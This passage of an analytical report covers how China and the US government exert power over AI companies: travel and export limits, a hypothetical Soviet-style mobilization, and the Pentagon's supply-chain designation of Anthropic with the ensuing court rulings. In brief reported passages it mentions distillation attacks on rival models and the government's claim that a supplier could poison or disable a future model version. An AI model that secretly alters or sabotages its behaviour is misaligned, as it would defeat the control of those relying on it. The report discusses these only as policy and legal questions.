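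China's immigration authority responded to the alarm by saying that the rules would not restrict normal travel, according to Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026). That may well be true for most people, but an AI engineer has more reason to worry, because officials need only a suspicion to act and much of what the engineer knows could count as sensitive technology. The travel approvals were also in place for months before the regulation.

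These controls let the state stop an engineer from taking a job in California or starting a company in Singapore, but they do not let it force that engineer to work on a project it favors. A DeepSeek researcher who dislikes a new assignment can still look for a job at ByteDance. The Soviet government faced a similar limit with Kapitsa, who could not leave the country but still left the bomb project.

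The restrictions could also drive away some of the people they are meant to keep. Bloomberg's report suggests that ambitious young specialists may now have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. Someone who leaves at 25 is unlikely to be on any list. This loss would be hard to see for years, whereas an approval system produces refusals at once.

### Deals

Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, makes AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and at the end of that year Meta announced that it was buying the company. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), citing Bloomberg, puts the price at $2 billion and reports that the Chinese government eventually made Meta undo the purchase. Beijing also took steps to limit American investment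 in companies with sensitive technology.

The Chinese government still had leverage over Manus after the company moved to Singapore. The founders were Chinese citizens who had started the business in China, so the government could pressure them personally and argue that its technology rules applied. Meta also had a reason to cooperate, because Chinese companies spend heavily on advertising on its platforms even though China blocks those platforms.

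Canceling the deal stopped an American company from owning Manus's code and employing its staff. Meta's engineers still kept whatever they had learned from Manus in the meantime, and the government's power to cancel a sale does not allow it to tell the start-up what to build next.

But it narrows the founders' choices. A Chinese start-up that cannot sell itself to an American company will need other buyers or investors, and most investment money in China comes from the state. Founders who expect this might set up abroad before they have any technology that Beijing could claim.

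### Products

By October 2026 the Chinese government had moved from discussing limits on foreign access to Chinese companies' AI models to drafting rules. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed changes to the country's list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) reports that the draft covers 40 technologies, with 23 in AI, including large models, AI agents and computing clusters, and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The draft would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26.

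The public had until 15 November to comment on the new list, but an interim requirement took effect immediately. Companies have to register before exporting the technologies concerned until the list is in force. Registration gives officials a record of who wants to export what, and a chance to intervene. The commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country.

In an earlier change to the same list, China added technology for personalized recommendations in August 2020, while the US government was trying to force a sale of TikTok. ByteDance then needed Chinese permission to sell the algorithm that chooses TikTok's videos, which gave Beijing a say in the sale even though it did not own TikTok.

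How much the new rules would limit foreign access to models depends on what counts as an export. Selling a model's training methods to a foreign company clearly counts. It is less clear whether a developer exports a model by posting its weights for anyone to download, or by letting foreign customers query it on servers in China.

The state has tighter control over products at home. Since August 2023, companies have generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering a chatbot or similar AI service to the public. Officials can demand changes before a launch, especially to what the system will say about politics. This gives the state a form of command over how a model behaves in public, but not over which model the developer trains.

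Export limits would come too late for the models that DeepSeek and Alibaba have already published, since foreign users have their own copies. The limits could keep the next generation of models in China, but the Jamestown Foundation argues that open models help Beijing extend its influence over international technical standards. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, many of their foreign users would probably also switch to someone else's.

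## What would happen if China mobilized its AI companies the Soviet way?

Nobody has reported a plan for a Soviet-style takeover of China's AI companies, so this is a thought experiment. The Wire China found no signs of a major investment in a Manhattan-type project for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Evidence about how a takeover might go comes from China's ongoing secret state project to build chip-making machines and from the government's crackdown on technology companies, which lasted from 2020 to 2022 and then eased.

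### China's secret chip project

Making the most advanced chips requires extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) machines, which print very fine circuits with light. Only ASML sells them, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen where former ASML engineers built a rough copy of one. They finished it in early 2025, but by that December it had not produced a working chip. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips.

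The project is part of a semiconductor strategy run by Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who heads the Communist Party's Central Science and Technology Commission. Huawei coordinates the companies and state institutes involved, which have thousands of engineers working on the project. Recruits at the laboratory work under false names. Huawei's chip staff often sleep at their workplaces and are not allowed to go home during the working week. Teams do not know what the others are doing, much as in Groves's compartments.

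The government also pays well. China's program to recruit chip experts from abroad offered signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Some recruits with foreign citizenship reportedly also got Chinese passports, although China bans dual nationality. The people who spoke to Reuters said copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans.

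An EUV machine suits this kind of project because a working original exists, and engineers can buy old ASML machines, take them apart and test whether their copy makes chips. Unlike the laboratory, an AI developer has customers to lose. It also has rivals, and what counts as a good model changes every few months.

### The Soviet powers applied to AI companies

The table compares the main powers in decree 9887 with what the Chinese government can do now.

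| Power in the 1945 decree | What China already has | What would be new | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One committee with binding orders (points 1–6) | Party commissions for science and for civil-military fusion | Orders telling named private companies what to train and by when | Rival companies, and provinces that back their own |
| A protected budget (points 7–9) | State banks, state investment funds and a national AI fund | One secret budget that also replaces the companies' lost sales | Money cannot buy enough chips while US export controls last |
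| Transfer of staff and facilities (points 10 and 12) | Travel approvals, and power to requisition equipment after declaring a mobilization | Moving engineers and data centers to a state project in peacetime | Engineers can resign or do less, and some companies have foreign shareholders |
| A ban on outside inquiry (point 11) | Secrecy laws and the example of the chip project | Hiding the work from regulators, stock exchanges and investors | The companies have public users and published models |
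| Intelligence support (point 13) | A law that requires companies and citizens to help intelligence agencies | Spying directed by the head of the AI project | Stolen weights need chips and soon go out of date |

Huawei would be the easiest company to absorb. It already coordinates the chip project, its founder briefs senior leaders on progress, and it is not publicly traded. At DeepSeek, Liang controls about two-thirds of the company, so officials would mainly have to persuade or remove one man, though if they removed him, its researchers might leave too. Alibaba would be harder to absorb because its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, and a committee that took it over would have to either run an online shopping business or separate the AI staff and chips from a cloud service that other Chinese companies use.

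The ban on inquiry could cause trouble within the Chinese government because it would exempt the project from the internet regulator's checks on what chatbots tell the public about politics. The party would probably accept that exemption only for models that were never released to the public.

Point 13 let Beria supervise atomic spying by both the security police and military intelligence. Chinese AI companies have learned from American models without spies. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax ran distillation attacks, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a rival's model without permission. A state project could do this on a larger scale, but American developers would have more reason to block it.

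The decree also put the Special Committee in charge of exploiting uranium deposits in countries the Soviet Union dominated, such as Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia. The equivalent foreign resource for China is advanced chips, but its government does not control the factories in Taiwan that make the best ones. Invading Taiwan would be more likely to wreck those factories than to secure their output, since they need Dutch machines, foreign materials and engineers willing to work.

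### Three forms of mobilization

The option closest to the Soviet model would be to seize the companies and merge their AI teams. Officials could redirect chips within weeks, but the new organization would then have to combine different software, data and working habits, and decide whose research to stop. Only the party leadership could reject a project. Engineers could quit or stop trying, so this option carries the greatest risk of losing expertise.

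A merger would also be hard to hide at first. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov saw that articles on nuclear fission had disappeared from American journals and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb. If DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all stopped publishing models in the same month, foreign governments would notice. Once established, however, a merged project could keep its results more secret than competing companies can.

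A second possibility resembles Hanford, where the government owned the plant and DuPont ran it. The Chinese state would own a very large pool of compute, and private companies would train models on it under contract. Engineers would keep their current employers and pay. A company could refuse the work, as DuPont eventually did, but a developer short of chips would find it hard to give up the state's compute. The state could keep selected training runs secret, though staff would still move between companies and talk about their work.

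China has begun to build this kind of compute. By mid-2024, the state had put more than $6.1 billion into eight planned national computing clusters and attracted over $28 billion from others, according to *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (2025). Together, those sums would cover less than a year of Anthropic's recent spending on compute and infrastructure. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that the agency overseeing China's central state-owned companies is pushing them to add more compute. The essay calls the result a "strategic exoskeleton" around the private companies. DeepSeek has shown that state-backed compute can attract a company without an order. When it was raising money, according to Lin, it preferred state-backed investors that could supply compute over those that could supply only money.

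The third option is for the state to keep steering companies as it does now, through investment, travel limits, standards and export rules. Founders still decide what to train, and officials can refuse a sale, a listing or an export. This option loses the least skill, but it offers the least secrecy and concentrates chips most slowly. The state can still coordinate a good deal this way. Zhang (2026), in *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty*, argues that the state's investment in DeepSeek ties the company's product development more closely to the rest of the Chinese AI supply chain, including chips.

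The contractor option looks best if Beijing wants one very large model quickly, because it would deliver most of the pooled compute without forcing rival teams into one organization. A takeover would make more sense if the government cared most about secrecy, or if a company refused to cooperate.

### How mobilization could work

The best argument for mobilization is that it would pool chips. At least six developers share China's stock of roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents, and outsiders don't know how it is divided. If the largest developer had a quarter of it, a national project could in principle have four times that developer's compute. OpenAI takes about a year to quadruple its compute, and the best Chinese models seem to be less than a year behind, so an order to share chips could, on paper, close the gap.

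China may also be wasting some of its chips. In early 2025, ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* reported that Chinese chips sat in small, scattered clusters, many of them underused. A committee that could override owners and provinces might get more computing from them without buying more chips.

The state could also end some costly rivalry. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 percent, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Lin describes companies poaching one another's researchers and more than 30 provincial governments backing rival companies, sometimes ones based in other provinces. A planner would see several teams doing similar work with too few chips, and the winners earning very little from it.

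The government also has some of the tools it would need. It controls whether leading engineers may travel, and state-affiliated investors supply most of the country's private-equity money. In 1945 the Soviet leadership began with less uranium than it needed for a single reactor, and it had a bomb four years later. A supporter of mobilization could fairly say that China's AI industry starts from a far stronger position.

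Giving a project priority for electricity would help little, because China is short of chips, not power. At the power use implied by OpenAI's figures, 1.9 million H100-equivalents would need about 2 gigawatts. Huawei's chips use more power for the same work, but even twice that amount would be a tiny share of China's generating capacity, which exceeds 3,000 gigawatts. A project might still need help to get a power line built quickly.

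### Chips at home and abroad

Pooling would give the project a one-time gain. After that, it would grow only as fast as it got new chips, and Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia. Beijing has made the shortage worse in the short run. Lin writes that it blocks Chinese companies from buying some advanced American chips they could legally get, because it wants them to use Huawei's.

The pool would also be less useful than its size suggests. Engineers could not easily use all the machines to train one model, because Nvidia's and Huawei's chips run different software and the machines are in many places. Some machines would have to keep serving existing users unless the government shut down services that businesses and local governments had just begun to rely on.

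China could also lose the chips it rents abroad if it mobilized, since a declared national AI project would give the US government a strong reason to cut them off. Estimates of that loss range from the equivalent of about a third of China's domestic stock, in which case pooling might still be worthwhile, to several times that stock. The case for mobilization therefore depends on how many chips China rents abroad, which outsiders know very poorly but Chinese officials can probably find out by asking the companies.

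### Revenue, rivals, staff and published models

Chinese AI companies earn little from AI, so the state could replace their lost sales more easily than the US government could replace OpenAI's or Anthropic's. The big cloud companies' investment would be harder to replace. In early 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI hardware over three years, or about $17.5 billion a year. The state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of AI support over five years, about $28 billion a year, but ChinaTalk points out that this also covers robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials. The state could pay for Alibaba's plan, though it would have to spend less on something else.

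The state would find it harder to replace competition than revenue. A committee choosing a national champion in 2022 would probably not have picked the hedge fund side project that became DeepSeek, and might have ordered its chips moved to a project it considered more promising. Merging the teams would also mean that a bad technical choice set back the whole country's AI effort instead of one company's.

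But the Soviet project did keep some variety, despite Kapitsa's objections. In 1955 the government opened a second weapon laboratory, partly to compete with the one at Sarov. A Chinese committee could do the same by keeping two or three teams apart and giving each a share of the chips, but it would lose part of the gain from pooling.

Staff are a bigger problem. Travel limits can keep engineers in China but cannot make them come up with good ideas. At the chip laboratory, a camera films each of about 100 recent graduates as they take machine parts apart and put them back together, and those who succeed get a bonus. That works because a supervisor can see whether the part fits. In AI research, most experiments fail even when the researcher works hard, so a manager cannot easily tell a researcher who has stopped caring from one who has had an unlucky month.

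The Cairo Review's central argument against a takeover is that a nationalized lab could lose its best researchers, slow down, and start working to look good in its superiors' reports, and then fall behind even with privileged access to state compute. No Chinese lab has gone through this, so the argument is a prediction. Soviet physicists did brilliant work under much worse pressure, but they had few alternatives and a bomb design that already worked, and a recent war had killed tens of millions of their compatriots.

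Finally, a secret project would have to stop publishing models, which Chinese developers do to attract attention, investors and staff. In a study that Lin cites, Chinese open models accounted for 17.1 percent of global AI model downloads and American ones for 15.9 percent. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that companies with few chips also publish because they struggle to serve users while training the next model, and a published model lets users run it on their own hardware.

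Nobody can recall the copies already abroad. They would do little harm to a project to build a better model, but China would lose influence over foreign developers as those copies aged. Officials have so far avoided that loss. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that in October 2026, days after the commerce ministry proposed its export controls, an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. The same account said the controls would not cover foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It also said that companies could keep selling as usual, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal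 as a sign that Beijing wants companies to know it could stop the releases.

A takeover could therefore destroy much of the companies' value to the state. The state would hold the chips, the buildings and the current weights, but it would still need the researchers to improve the models, and the takeover would give those researchers reasons to leave or slow down. This danger seems greatest for a forced merger and much smaller for contracts on state-owned compute.

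### The crackdown of 2020 to 2022

The Chinese government has already shown how harshly it can treat private technology companies. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticized China's financial regulators. Early the next month they stopped the $37 billion share listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate. In April 2021 the government fined Alibaba $2.75 billion, about 4 percent of its 2019 sales in China, for monopolistic practices.

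*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a much wider campaign. Regulators opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after its American listing. State bodies took board seats in some companies, and new rules ruined much of the for-profit tutoring industry. Singer and Sheehan think the leadership felt secure enough to do this because the economy grew 8.4 percent in 2021 and many party officials believed that China had caught up with the United States in important areas of AI.

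That confidence did not last. Growth fell to 3.1 percent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 showed that Chinese developers were behind. In April 2023 the internet regulator proposed requiring AI developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output, which was effectively impossible. Chinese scholars objected and Baidu lobbied quietly, and the regulator softened the final version that July. It registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024.

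The figures do not support blaming the slump on the crackdown alone. Growth was high in 2021, when the campaign was at its peak. It fell in 2022, during harsh pandemic lockdowns and a property crisis, and the United States imposed new chip controls that October. Singer and Sheehan do not estimate how much of the damage came from the crackdown. The ruin of the tutoring companies probably added to youth unemployment, since they had hired many graduates, but the national figure does not show by how much.

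Investment is a better measure of confidence, though other factors affect it too. In 2017, Chinese companies attracted 48 percent of global equity funding for AI start-ups. In the first quarter of 2025, more than two years after the government had begun to relax, venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups was almost 50 percent lower than a year earlier, even though DeepSeek became world-famous that quarter. Investors may have remembered what happened to Ant, but Singer and Sheehan also blame slow growth and geopolitics, and American rules had made it harder for US investors to put money into Chinese AI.

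The crackdown appears to have done little technical damage. Alibaba paid its fine and went on to build Qwen, one of the world's most widely used families of open models. But the crackdown mainly targeted finance, online commerce and data, and the government did not take over any research team. It is therefore better evidence of how coercion affects investors than of how it would affect engineers.

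After Hiroshima showed Stalin that his country was behind, he put the atomic project under Beria within two weeks. Chinese leaders instead loosened the rules and let their companies compete after ChatGPT showed that those companies were behind. Singer and Sheehan see a pattern in which Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and relax it when they feel weak. Their theory is based on only a few policy changes, but if it holds, falling behind the United States would make a Soviet-style takeover less likely.

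### Does Beijing want general AI?

A government that mainly wanted factories, hospitals and offices to use AI would want many companies to offer cheap models, so it would have little reason to seize AI developers. A single national project makes sense only if leaders believe that AGI could come soon and that the first country to reach it will gain a decisive advantage.

ChinaTalk presented the dispute as a debate between a believer and a skeptic, and judged in early 2025 that the skeptic had the better case. The Politburo had called for the development of "general artificial intelligence" in 2023, but the Chinese term can also mean AI that handles several kinds of task. An article in *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, later explained it in roughly that sense. An industry ministry funding round listed AGI among its aims but called for data centers with only 1,024 chips, when American companies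 were building clusters of 100,000. ChinaTalk found no centralized push and said a sudden concentration of resources, along with a change in official tone, would be a sign of one.

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, disagrees. He traces the goal of AGI from the national AI plan of 2017 through a state-backed AGI institute founded in Beijing in 2020, city programs in Beijing and Shanghai, and the government's "AI+" plan of August 2025, which sets AI adoption goals up to 2035. In his view, advanced research and wide adoption are the two main parts of one strategy, so evidence that Beijing cares about adoption does not show that it is indifferent to AGI.

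That last point is a good one, and the institute and city programs are clearly more than talk. But Johnson relies heavily on plans, and he reads the AI+ plan's language about software agents and smart devices as a commitment to "applied AGI". Singer and Sheehan treat the same campaign more as a rallying cry than a plan of action. Even if Johnson is right about the goal, a strategy that also needs wide adoption would suffer if the government took models off the market.

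Later writing mostly emphasizes adoption. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a US congressional commission on China, describes China as organized around open development and rapid deployment, partly because it lacks advanced chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also attributes China's approach to a mix of industry constraints and government policy. It is therefore unclear what Beijing would choose if it had plenty of chips. Yang and Zhang (2026) suggest that Beijing might not regret its present course, because the United States could build the best models and still lose if most of the value comes from cheap, widespread use.

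State scientists who do want AGI may not need the private companies. *Wuhan's AI Development*, by Hannas, Chang and Chou, reports that China's top state-funded institutes are exploring AI that learns by interacting with its physical surroundings, with Wuhan as a test bed. The clearest commitments to AGI through large language models come from company heads. Liang has called AGI DeepSeek's destination, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called it his company's ultimate goal. A takeover would put these executives under officials who have so far shown less interest in AGI.

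The Cairo Review lists five conditions under which Beijing might act more forcefully:

- an indispensable company resists the state's guidance
- a model causes a serious safety or political incident
- China faces a war, an acute crisis over Taiwan, or sanctions that threaten its access to compute
- American labs cross a dangerous threshold while China depends on private firms with different priorities
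- the state loses control of compute, for example because developers rely on data centers abroad

It predicts that officials would start with tighter licensing, guaranteed access to models and control over who gets chips, and would seize a company only if those measures failed.

Something close to the fourth condition arose in 2026. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, against China. The commerce ministry met with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Officials discussed limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models, making leaks of AI technology a national security offense and restricting who may fund start-ups. These measures would keep technology in the country or foreign money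 out, but the companies would still decide what to train.

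## What power does the US government have over private AI companies?

No US statute gives the government a monopoly on AI. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred private companies from owning plutonium plants, but any American company may train a frontier model, own its weights and sell access to it. Officials who want something from an AI company have to offer it a contract or use laws that Congress wrote mainly for other industries.

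### What the law allows

The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, comes closest to letting the government command a private AI company. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that the government mostly uses it for priority orders, which move the government to the front of the queue for something a company already sells. Groves's AAA rating worked in much the same way. The president can also require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. The government used these broader powers to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War, but presidents have seldom used them since. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration both used them to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

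Another part of the Act lets the government demand information. In 2023 President Joe Biden used it to order AI developers to report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights, but the Trump administration later rescinded the order.

The original Act also allowed the president to requisition property. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. A few other laws still let the government seize factories whose owners refuse military orders, but no president has tried to use one against an AI company. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

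Congress has to keep renewing the Defense Production Act. Most of the Act's powers expire on 30 September 2026, and a House bill would extend them by five years (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Act lapsed for several weeks in the autumn of 2025. According to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, agencies could not sign new priority contracts during the lapse, though they could arguably place new orders under some existing ones.

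Export controls let the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. A company may also need a license to share controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States. In AI, the government had used these rules mainly to limit sales of chips to China.

The government is also a customer, and it can refuse to buy from a company that rejects its terms. Two laws let officials go further and bar a supplier from government work as a "supply chain risk". Congress passed the first, now known as section 3252, for the military in 2010, and a broader one for all federal agencies in 2018. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, found only one publicly reported case of either law being used before 2026.

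| Instrument | What it lets the government do | Can it make a company build something new? |
|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | Get an existing product ahead of other customers | No |
| Compelled contracts and allocation | Make a company accept work, and set conditions on its services | Disputed; no court has decided it for AI |
| Export controls | Stop a product or knowledge from reaching foreigners without a license | No |
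| Procurement terms | Buy only from companies that accept its conditions | Only if the company agrees |
| Supply-chain designation | Keep a company out of government contracts and subcontracts | No |

### Could the government order a different model?

Rozenshtein wrote his analysis in February 2026, the day after the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Anthropic's contract terms barred two uses of its Claude models. Rozenshtein considers two orders the government might give. It could demand the same model without the contractual limits, or demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove restrictions from the model itself.

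For the first demand, the government could argue that it wants an existing product on different terms. It could point to the Act's language about allocating services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of what it sells, and that nobody can buy Claude without them. Federal regulations normally let a company reject a priority order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can override that. Rozenshtein thinks that neither side has an easy case, but that the Act's breadth slightly favors the government.

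A retrained model looks much more like a new product. Some federal agencies believe the Act can force companies to make things they do not ordinarily supply. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that Congress would have clearly said so if it had meant to allow that. The government could point out that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology, but courts have recently been skeptical of agencies that claim vast powers under vague laws.

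The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request. The FBI relied on a general law about court orders. The government would have a stronger basis under the Defense Production Act, which at least expressly lets it compel companies to act. Forced retraining would also raise a free-speech question that no court has settled, since a developer might argue that its training choices express its values.

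Rozenshtein's view that the government has a somewhat stronger case on the first demand is more persuasive because he later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. He also thinks the government might not need to win. A company that refuses an order under the Act risks criminal penalties, so a credible threat could be enough to make it comply.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The military version, Claude Gov, had looser terms than the commercial one and allowed work such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks and attacks targets by itself. Anthropic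 could not see how the military used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, accepted this arrangement for some time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop all the limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for what AI could do for surveillance. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts.

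The dispute worsened that month when an Anthropic executive reportedly asked the contractor Palantir about Claude's role in the 3 January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Pentagon officials took this as a sign that the company might interfere with a future mission. Amodei told them that Anthropic had no objection to the use of its tools in the operation.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to keep out and the second that the country cannot do without it.

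Amodei refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, much as DuPont stayed at Hanford until General Electric could replace it. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told all military contractors to end any commercial activity with Anthropic. Hours after that, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

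On 2 March, the next business day, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote a four-page memorandum describing Anthropic as a hostile company that might disable or alter its model during a war. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March. That same day, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

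### Two courts

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had used both supply-chain laws, and Congress requires challenges under the 2018 law to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). But on 8 April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

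Lin's final ruling, on 27 August, was almost entirely in Anthropic's favor. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. The 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin read this as meaning hidden acts such as hacking, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract negotiation.

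She also found the government's reasons hard to believe. Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once it is running on military systems, and the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before using it. The government dropped its early claim that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation and argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version, which any AI supplier could do. Hegseth did not have the written analysis of milder measures that the law requires, and Michael assessed the risk while he was negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's order to contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic.

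Lin threw out the designation and barred agencies from carrying out the president's ban, but she stressed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude at any time. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal. According to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026), the government told the appeals court that her ruling did not affect the case there, because the two designations were separate actions under different laws.

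The appeals court agreed on 25 September and upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) rests on the wording of the 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the law does not require a bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and its restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

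Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reply that the Pentagon cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". The Pentagon would need new versions, and Anthropic would decide how each one behaved. The majority judges thought Hegseth could cut off Anthropic entirely instead of examining every contractor's possible uses of Claude. They rejected the free-speech claim because they thought he had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

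In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that the other verbs in the law, such as "sabotage", show that "manipulate" means something deliberately deceptive. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority's point about new versions is strong in practice, because a military that holds a working copy of a model still depends on the developer for the next one, and a frontier model is out of date within about a year. But this is true of every AI supplier, so on the majority's reading, the Pentagon could probably designate any company that trains its models to refuse some requests, as all the leading American developers do.

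The rulings conflict less than they seem to on what counts as a risk, because the two laws use different words. They do conflict on why the government acted. Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February supports the appeals court, because it tied the designation to the contract term from the start. His posts of 27 February, which accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal", support Lin. Michael's email five days later is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. It fits the majority's theory better, because a new contract would have removed the limits that worried the Pentagon.

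Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The court had not yet decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that had favored the executive branch. That is a small sample, but it shows that the full court is willing to overrule its own panels. Until it does so here, the designation under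 the 2018 law remains in force.

### Controls on releases

The Pentagon case was about what the government buys. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes how, in the summer of 2026, the government also began to influence what AI companies could sell to everyone else. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement.

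On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

An export rule that bars foreigners from access to an AI model can also take the model off the American market. AI services have customers in many countries and developers employ engineers of many nationalities, so it would be very difficult to keep a model from all foreigners while still selling it to Americans.

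Lawfare argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, whatever the order says. That seems right about the incentives, since after June a company that declined to share a model early had good reason to expect trouble at launch. But a licensing law would normally require published standards, deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026), from The Information, reports that officials would not disclose details of the arrangement. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging agencies in court, so a company that loses a model to such a decision has fewer legal options than Anthropic had against the Pentagon.

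The evidence for a lasting system is still weak, since it consists of one forced withdrawal and one limited release within a few weeks. A company might also resist harder if a ban lasted for months, because the lost sales would begin to hurt it more than offending the government would.

### Promises and a proposed law

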